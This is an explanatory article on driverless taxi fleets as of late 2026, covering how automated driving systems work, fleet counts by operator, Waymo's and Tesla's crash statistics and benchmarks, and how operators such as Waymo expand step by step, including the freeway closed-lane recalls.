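# What robotaxi failures teach about deploying autonomous AI systems

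## What is a robotaxi, and who runs driverless fleets today?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. A passenger orders it through a phone app and pays for the trip much as with any other ride-hailing service, but the car has no human driver and, in some models, no steering wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, run smaller ones, and the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in China, the Gulf and parts of Europe.

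These fleets are the largest group of machine-learning systems that act in public without a person supervising each move. Their failures happen on streets in front of witnesses, and American operators must report serious crashes to a federal regulator. The public record of their failures is therefore much fuller than the record for open-ended AI agents, which plan and act through software tools on tasks whose range isn't fixed in advance. How far the lessons from robotaxis apply to such agents depends on what a driverless car does and who is responsible for it when it makes a mistake.

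### How the car drives

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver while it is engaged. It repeats the following steps many times a second. It senses the car's surroundings with cameras, radar and, in most fleets, lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Software merges the signals into a list of cars, people, kerbs and traffic lights, with a position and speed for each, and works out the car's own position among them. It then predicts where moving objects may go over the next few seconds, and plans a path and speed that fit those predictions and the traffic rules. Finally, it sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

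Suppose a delivery van is stopped in the lane ahead with its hazard lights on. The sensing software has to recognise that the van is parked rather than waiting in a queue. The prediction software has to allow for an oncoming car and for a cyclist who may swing out around the van. The planner compares waiting behind the van with crossing the centre line, and chooses to wait until the oncoming car has passed. A fraction of a second later, the software repeats the whole calculation with new data, and the answer may change. Early errors affect the later steps, so if the sensing software misses traffic cones, the planner can compute a smooth path into a closed lane.

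Companies build the loop differently. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. Some engineers train one large neural network to cover most of the sequence, which makes sensing, prediction and planning harder to inspect separately. Much of the training happens off the road. Baidu's simulator Apollo World, launched in November 2026, produces artificial camera and lidar data for up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Baidu equates that to about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver. The comparison holds for distance, but the simulated kilometres may not contain the same unexpected events as real ones.

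### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere, in any conditions a human could manage). For robotaxis, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road throughout and correct it. A Level 4 system drives itself within stated conditions and stops safely if it cannot continue, without help from anyone in the car. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over when prompted.

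The levels describe who is responsible for watching the road, not how well the car drives. Tesla's Model Y shows the difference, because private owners and Tesla's taxi fleet use the same car with different systems. Private owners in the United States can buy driver-assistance software that Tesla labels "supervised", which is Level 2. The Model Ys in the taxi fleet carry automated driving systems that individual buyers could not yet get in early October 2026, according to a CNBC report that also ran in Formosa Deportiva as *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). A Level 2 car that goes a month without a mistake is still Level 2, because its owner has to be ready to step in on every trip.

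This is also why the industry separates out rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver or safety driver in the vehicle. When a trained person is aboard, nobody can be sure whether the software or the person avoided a crash. Waymo reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, and compares its crash record over those miles with a human benchmark, the crash rate expected of human drivers on comparable roads. When Baidu (2026) announced its first road tests in London, it reported that its cars had driven over 330 million autonomous kilometres by May, more than 220 million of them fully driverless. Up to a third of Baidu's total was therefore driven with a person on board, and only the driverless distance, some 137 million miles, is comparable to Waymo's.

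### Limits, stops and the people in the background

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, including places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. According to WeRide's *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025), the company ran driverless taxis in late 2025 in a demonstration zone of just over 150 square kilometres in Beijing, with a day shift from 7:30 a.m. to 10 p.m. Passengers notice limits on area and hours. Other limits, such as how much rain or fog the system may drive in, are less visible but just as binding. A domain can also shrink. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, and they have kept to surface streets there since, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

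The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue, for example because it has reached the edge of its domain or a part has failed. A car whose lidar fails on a city street might slow down, pull over to the kerb, switch on its hazard lights and wait for staff to collect it. The risk is minimal rather than zero because a stopped car can be a hazard too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Reuters' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

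A safety driver is a person in a test vehicle who is expected to take over when the system errs. Nearly every company has its own name for the job. Baidu calls them safety operators, Tesla calls them safety monitors, and Waymo calls them autonomous specialists. In July 2026, Waymo was driving its newest model, a Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present, while it prepared to remove specialists from its other cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. A company can therefore have supervised and unsupervised cars on the road in the same week. Zoox's vehicles and Tesla's two-seat Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use.

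Remote assistance staff respond to a driverless car's requests or suggest a path, normally without steering it. For example, if a fallen branch blocks half a street, the car may stop and send its camera images with a request to confirm that it can pass on the left. An employee confirms, or draws a route on a screen. The driving system still checks the route against its sensors and drives the car.

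### The fleets in November 2026

There is no official worldwide count of robotaxis. The figures come from recall filings, a state register and the companies' own statements, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The best figure for the size of Waymo's fleet comes from two software recalls. A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a fleet has a safety defect, usually fixed by an over-the-air update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo filed both on 19 November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on the NHTSA file. That count includes robotaxis with the fifth and sixth generations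 of Waymo's system and may include some that do not yet carry the public. It is consistent with CNBC's figure of over 4,000 in commercial operation in early October. CNBC also reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 18 a day for each car. Waymo serves 15 US cities, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles keeps a public register of every vehicle that a company may run without a driver in the state. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 Tesla vehicles on it on 25 November. Tesla Mag is a French fan site that writes with the help of AI tools, so its count would be weak evidence on its own, but its figure for the week before, 1,507, matches that of Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Waymo had fewer vehicles on the same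 register, 1,321, but registration does not mean that a car is carrying riders, as Teslarati warned. When the Cybercab entered service in September, Tesla claimed a total of one million unsupervised miles, which TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* compared with Waymo's total of more than 200 million.

Early reports also overstated the number of Cybercabs. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) described a deployment of about 1,000 in Austin when the Texas register listed 45. Tesla may have meant the 1,000 as a plan. Comparing robotaxi counts requires a date and a source for each.

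Zoox is much smaller. Its fleet had around 100 vehicles in March 2026, according to a spokesperson cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox robotaxis to roam in more San Francisco neighborhoods* (2026). The company has since received a federal exemption that allows it to deploy 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026) reported. It charges for rides only in Las Vegas. *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026), from Focal News, a small local outlet, reports nearly one million passengers so far.

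Pony.ai discloses the most about its fleet of the Chinese operators. It had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its chief financial officer in *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*, a report by the Hong Kong newspaper am730. That was 40 per cent more than the 1,975 it had three months earlier, according to the company's own *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services* (2026). It aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year. WeRide's count of nearly 750 is more than a year old and almost certainly too low now.

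ChinaTechNews.com calls Baidu's service, Apollo Go, the largest in China, but Baidu (2026) reports cities and kilometres in its third-quarter results, not the number of vehicles. Apollo Go completed 3.2 million driverless trips in the first quarter of 2026, or about 36,000 a day. Very roughly, that would take 2,000 cars at Waymo's average number of daily trips per car, or 1,400 at the 25 daily trips that WeRide claims for its busiest cars in Guangzhou. These estimates rely on other companies' trip rates and leave out any cars that were idle or testing, but they suggest that Pony.ai may now have the larger fleet, even if Apollo Go gives more rides.

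| Operator | Robotaxis | Who gives the count | Where | Service reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | 4,488 (November 2026) | Waymo's recall filings, via Tiền Phong | 15 US cities | Over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Tesla | 1,556 in Texas: 822 Cybercabs, 734 Model Ys (25 November 2026) | Texas register, as read by Tesla Mag | Eight US cities, five of them in Texas | One million unsupervised miles in total by September 2026 |
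| Zoox (Amazon) | About 100 (March 2026) | Company spokesperson, to the Los Angeles Times | Las Vegas (paid); San Francisco, Austin and Miami (free) | Nearly one million passengers in total |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Not in Baidu's quarterly results | None | 30 cities worldwide, some for testing only | 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, about 250,000 a week |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (end of September 2026) | Chief financial officer, via am730 | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and others | Robotaxi revenue of $17.8 million in the third quarter of 2026 |
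| WeRide | Nearly 750 (October 2025) | Company results | Guangzhou, Beijing, Abu Dhabi and others | Up to 25 trips a day per car in Guangzhou |

Tesla's robotaxi history is much shorter than Waymo's. Tesla began its taxi service in June 2025 using only Model Ys, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys*. The Cybercab did not expand beyond Austin until 19 November 2026, when it reached Dallas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026).

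### Timeline

- 2009: Google starts the self-driving car project that later becomes Waymo.
- March 2018: An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
- October 2020: Waymo opens rides without a safety driver to the general public in the Phoenix area.
- October 2023: A robotaxi of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injures a pedestrian in San Francisco.
- June 2025: Tesla starts its robotaxi service in Austin.
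- August 2026: Zoox carries its first paying passengers, in Las Vegas.
- September 2026: Tesla puts the Cybercab into public service in Austin.
- November 2026: California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo files two software recalls.

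## How safe are driverless cars, and how do we know?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, and for injuries it is strong. Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The reduction was 95 per cent for crashes with a serious injury or a death. Outside researchers who used a different method got a similar result for injuries. The evidence on deaths is much more limited, and no other American operator has a record long and open enough for the same comparison.

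The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
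| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury crash, front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Human drivers don't report every scraped bumper, and nobody records how far they drive on each street. The "expected" column is therefore an estimate that depends on several choices.

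Location affects the comparison with human drivers most. To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its rate is therefore 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71 per cent below it in Phoenix, a difference that arises mostly because human drivers crash more often in San Francisco.

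Waymo also restricts the benchmark to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. It then corrects for injury crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 per cent of all injury crashes, so 68 recorded crashes become 100 in the benchmark. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

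Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. Waymo therefore compares crashed vehicles per mile for its own fleet and for human drivers. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure as the human benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

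Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash is included in Waymo's total. This avoids arguments about blame, but it means the totals don't show how often the software caused a crash. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either.

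### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's researchers published this method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million rider-only miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. They found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and 96 per cent fewer at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries. Peer reviewers assess a paper's reasoning but don't normally check the crash counts themselves.

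In a study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead of police records. They compared the claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, adjusted by postcode. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than the human benchmark. Claims include some information about responsibility, which Waymo's crash counts leave out. But two injury claims are very few, and the study isn't independent of Waymo. Its earlier version, which covered 3.8 million miles, had six authors, three of whom also wrote Waymo's crash papers.

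The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that operators of Level 4 cars sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes would or might have been reported. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

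The studies agree less closely on individual cities. Teoh and colleagues put the overall reduction in San Francisco at 35 per cent. Their human injury-crash rate there was 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of the human benchmark Waymo uses. They used the whole urban area, didn't weight it towards the busy districts where Waymo drives, and added nothing for unreported crashes. Even compared with this lower rate, Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less therefore holds under a very different method, but the exact percentage for a single city isn't very reliable.

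The IIHS paper is a preprint, and it relies on Waymo for mileage and on the operators for crash descriptions. The operators' descriptions can distort results. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Jang had a language model read the same kind of descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording. In the IIHS study, at least two readers had to agree on each case, which guards against individual mistakes but not against a slanted description.

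### What can three serious crashes show?

In June 2026, Waymo published an update on 220 million miles, with 94 per cent fewer serious or fatal crashes than expected, or 47 fewer. Dividing 47 by 0.94 gives 50 expected crashes, which leaves three that happened. (Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives 45 fewer, which implies 48 expected and again three observed.)

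Chance could easily have made the count one or six instead of three. Statisticians usually allow for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. A fleet with a true average of 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about one time in 40, and a fleet with a true average of 0.6 would have three or more equally often. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of between 82 and 99 per cent from the 50 expected.

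Even the lower end of that range would be a large improvement. But the second digit of "94 per cent" means very little, since one more serious crash would have lowered the figure to 92 per cent.

The count has also stayed at three while the fleet added about 100 million miles. Waymo's figures imply three serious crashes against 38 expected through December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, and three against 58 expected through June 2026. This is encouraging but provisional, because Waymo takes the severity of an injury from the police report and marks the case as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time.

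Results for a single city can be even weaker evidence. Waymo reported in its June update that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where it expected human drivers to have about 1.2. But human drivers who averaged 1.2 would also have none about 30 per cent of the time.

### How many miles would prove that fewer people die?

Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so they take more driving to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile and *C* the confidence required, the distance is

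n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (ln(20) divided by the human rate). Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance on average, and the chance of their causing none is only 5 per cent, so a fleet that caused none would probably be safer.

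Waymo's total at the end of June was less than 4 million miles short of that distance, and its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. But the calculation applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. It includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category, so at most three of the crashes in that count can have been fatal, whoever was at fault. The count covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas and excludes "unknown" cases, so it may have missed other fatal crashes involving a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for any Level 4 operator through 2024.

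By the same method, a fleet with one death would need to drive about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is lower than the human rate, and a fleet with three deaths would need about 711 million.

RAND's benchmark is also a national average that includes freeways, so the IIHS data for surface streets in Waymo's cities give a closer comparison. Human drivers there were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. One fatal crash would be convincingly fewer than expected, but two or three could still be luck. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 42 years.

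These calculations all assume that the risk per mile stays the same, but software updates change it. Jang, who writes about insurance pricing, treats each release as a sudden change in risk, which makes Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 systems different risks to insure. Strictly, the mile count would restart at zero with each release. A release that stayed on the road for three months would cover about 52 million miles at Waymo's current pace. Even with no deaths, that would only rule out a death rate above roughly 5.8 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate in RAND's calculation.

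Waymo pools data from its software releases, as researchers have done for earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Its figures can be used to check roughly whether pooling hides a decline in safety. Over the miles added between the December and June editions, the cars had about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles, down from 0.71 before. The rate of airbag crashes rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32. Neither change suggests that the newer software is much worse, although a new fault that rarely causes a crash could take months to affect either rate.

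### Why Tesla's clean record supports much less

Tesla's October 2026 safety report on its robotaxis covers 3.11 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). If that estimate is sound, luck is unlikely to explain the record, because human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash only about once in 9,000 attempts.

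Tesla's record of 3.11 million miles is still too short to show much about severe crashes. Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla drove about two thirds of those miles, implies that human drivers would average only about half a serious crash over that distance, so more often than not they would have none. The same is true of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, where Tesla's own estimate was little more than half a collision. The record also doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average about two injury crashes over the same distance, and would have none about one time in eight.

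Tesla's total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor or in test cars. Waymo's does the same, which is reasonable for a measure of driverless safety, but the "zero" covers only part of Tesla's automated driving. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its editors produced with AI, reports that two Cybercab test cars with human drivers were in injury crashes in September. It also counts 43 crash reports for the taxi service, with a median speed before impact of 1 mph. Tesla keeps its robotaxis on slow surface streets and in car parks, so the benchmark needs to match those conditions closely.

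Outsiders can't easily check whether the crashes and miles a company reports cover the same kind of driving. Tesla has withheld descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, Fortune (2026) reported, whereas Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash in its analysis. Reporting more miles doesn't solve this problem. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that when Tesla claimed that total in December, it didn't make clear whether the miles included supervised driving.

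Some of Tesla's critics have made the opposite mistake by comparing all its reported crashes with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compared nine Tesla crashes in about 500,000 miles, all with a safety monitor aboard, with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. But the federal reports on Tesla's crashes include bumps that no ordinary driver would report. If only 22 per cent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, as IIHS found across the Level 4 fleets it studied, there would be about two, or one per 250,000 miles. Jacobs estimates that human drivers crash once per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. Nine crashes are too few to show whether Tesla's robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers.

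### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo chose the benchmark, recorded the mileage and wrote or co-wrote most of the studies. Quartz reported that critics have called for more independent evaluation. Waymo replies that its crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study largely supports this. However, the mileage comes from Waymo alone, because no national rule requires operators to disclose it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect it by month and location.

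They also warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo argues that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars affect road safety today, and explains that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. The Swiss Re study partly addresses the problem by comparing Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. This comparison helps account for the better safety equipment in newer cars, but some of their drivers may still have been drunk, distracted or aggressive.

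Empty cars make the injury figures for driverless cars look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had no passengers when they crashed. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference between the share of driverless crashes that injure someone and the share of human crashes that do. Waymo has a good reply, which is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82 per cent. Empty cars may therefore partly explain why Waymo's crashes are milder, but not why it has so few.

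Robotaxis could also add traffic, and the effect on crashes depends on which trips they replace. A robotaxi could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. If it replaces a train journey or a walk, it removes no human driving, so any crash on the way is an extra one. Waymo does not account for this difference when it argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased.

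The objection that the cars drive only in certain places is harder to answer. Critics point out that Waymo's data come from urban roads it has mapped in advance, in cities with little snow. Excluding freeways from both sides of the comparison keeps it fair, but it means that the 82 per cent figure cannot be used to judge whether California was right to bar the cars from freeways.

A fleet with a low average crash rate can also have a particular defect that the average doesn't reveal. A car that drives past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars have done, adds nothing to the crash count unless it hits something. Waymo breaks its crashes down by type and includes those in which someone runs into a stopped Waymo, so a fault that causes many collisions should show up. It also uses the statistics to check its decisions after release, and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new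 version is safe enough. The two recalls of November 2026 were for defects of this sort, in a fleet whose average crash rate was already far lower than that of human drivers.

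## How do operators extend a driverless service step by step?

Operators usually change one condition at a time. They start with a car that already drives without a human driver somewhere, then add another city, a faster type of road, a new vehicle or a larger group of passengers. If the cars then perform badly, the operator can undo the last change. Waymo added freeways this way in November 2025, and Dallas and Houston in 2026. Within a year of opening freeways, it had withdrawn its fleet from them twice because the cars kept driving into closed lanes.

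### Writing the domain down

An operational design domain has to be precise enough for engineers to test and regulators to enforce. "City streets in good weather" is too vague to test or enforce. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing these domains, sorts a domain's conditions into three groups. Scenery means the physical surroundings, such as regions, types of road, lanes, junctions, bridges and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, light, smoke or dust, and whether the car has a data connection. Dynamic elements are the car's own speed and the traffic around it, including emergency vehicles.

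For each condition, the operator states what the system can handle. A domain might include light rain and roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, but exclude snow. It can also combine conditions, allowing heavy rain at 25 mph but not at 65. Roadworks fit awkwardly into this scheme because the standard classes them as scenery, like bridges, even though a road crew can set them up overnight and move them an hour later.

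In California, the domain is part of an operator's permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for Waymo's public service on 21 November 2025. Waymo then had to ask a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

Operators don't always use everything a permit allows. In March 2024 the commission let Waymo carry passengers on local roads and freeways, at up to 65 mph, in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Waymo said it had "no immediate plans" to use the freeways, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It began offering freeway rides to the public 20 months later.

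A list of permitted conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs, but those frequencies affect how well test results carry over to a new place. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. The same program is 94 per cent accurate on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, 86 per cent accurate on 100 of cats and 900 of dogs, and 90.7 per cent accurate when cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany.

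Wiesbrock's main example is obstacle detection for automatic trains, but the argument applies just as well to a robotaxi in a new city. Cyclists, heavy rain and roadworks may be inside the domain in both the old and new cities but far more common in the new one. A good record in Phoenix is therefore only partial evidence about Houston, so operators have a reason to repeat the early steps in each city.

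### Keeping the cars inside it

Maps and routing software enforce most of the limits on where driverless cars can go. The software plans routes using only roads the operator has marked as open to them. If the operator removes freeways from that set, the software plans every trip on surface streets. The car doesn't have to recognise a freeway to avoid it, so the limit holds even when the car's sensing is poor.

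Weather limits are harder to enforce because conditions change during a trip. An operator can stop sending cars into an area once rain or fog passes a set threshold, but a street may already be flooded by then. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in May 2026 after an empty one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away.

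In that case, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop on faster roads when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The sensors were therefore not the main problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all affected cars by 20 April, according to NHTSA. These changes evidently weren't enough, since Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

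Closed lanes are harder still. An operator can load planned closures into the map before a trip, but crews sometimes start early or move their cones, and police close lanes after a crash without notice. The car then has to detect the closure itself.

### Entering a city

When Waymo enters a new city, people first drive its cars to record the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals for the map. Next, the cars drive themselves with a specialist on board who can take over. Once Waymo decides the system is ready to drive alone, it removes the specialist, and at first only employees ride. Then it admits people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app.

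On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that employees would be the first passengers when it removed the specialists in San Diego and three other cities. By mid-November it was serving customers in San Diego, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the employee-only step there lasted at most a little over four months.

The waiting-list step took about six months in both Dallas and Houston. Waymo opened the two cities to people on its list in February, then to everyone on 4 August in Dallas and 20 August in Houston. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people from the list in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston, so the service was already large. A waiting list lets the operator control how quickly demand grows, but it does much less to limit what the cars meet on the road, because a cyclist or a set of traffic cones is just as difficult whoever the passenger is.

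Waymo's announcements of these openings give the number of riders but no crash results for the city, so outsiders can see when the company moved to the next step in Dallas but not what evidence it relied on.

Operators also repeat these steps on a smaller scale within a city that is already open. When Waymo opened Dallas to everyone, it was still testing driverless cars at the Love Field airport terminals and had yet to start driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it described as the last step before offering those routes to the public. In Nashville, Waymo let selected teenagers ride alone before it opened accounts to all 13- to 17-year-olds in September, within a 50-square-mile area. A new vehicle model, such as the Hyundai IONIQ 5, also starts again with a specialist on board.

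Tesla carried passengers before it removed the safety monitors from its cars, whereas Waymo, in its recent cities, admitted the public only after the specialist had left. Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with monitors on board, and the driverless miles in its safety report begin seven months later, on 22 January 2026.

An advantage of Tesla's order is that the company could learn how passengers behave, where they want to be picked up and how they react to a sudden stop, while someone was there to step in. But those supervised months provide little evidence of how the cars would have driven alone. Waymo's order gives it some driverless experience before any customer gets in. Its employees can at least decline a ride, but under either company's approach, pedestrians and other drivers share the road with the driverless car from its first mile.

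### Waymo opens the freeways

Waymo had wanted to drive on freeways since Google started the project in 2009, and it also expanded onto them gradually. At first, its cars drove on them only with a safety driver. In 2024, it let employees in Phoenix ride on freeways without one. On 12 November 2025, it opened freeway trips to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, starting with some riders. Riders could state a preference for freeways in the app, and Waymo might then match them with a freeway trip, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways*. Miami and Austin followed.

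In some ways a freeway is easier than a city street, since it has no cross traffic and very few pedestrians. Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's two chief executives, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering at Waymo, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there. Within a year, Waymo's cars had trouble with both construction and police activity, risks the company had identified before it opened the service.

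### The first closed lanes

The first failures Waymo reported came five months after the opening. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received notice of closures and responded to them. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

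On 18 May, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Either Waymo had already lifted its April restriction or the restriction had never applied there. The cause was partly different from that in Phoenix, where the cars hadn't recognised the signs. Waymo found that the software in the Bay Area cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car could therefore have detected the cones and still swerved into the closed lane to avoid merging traffic.

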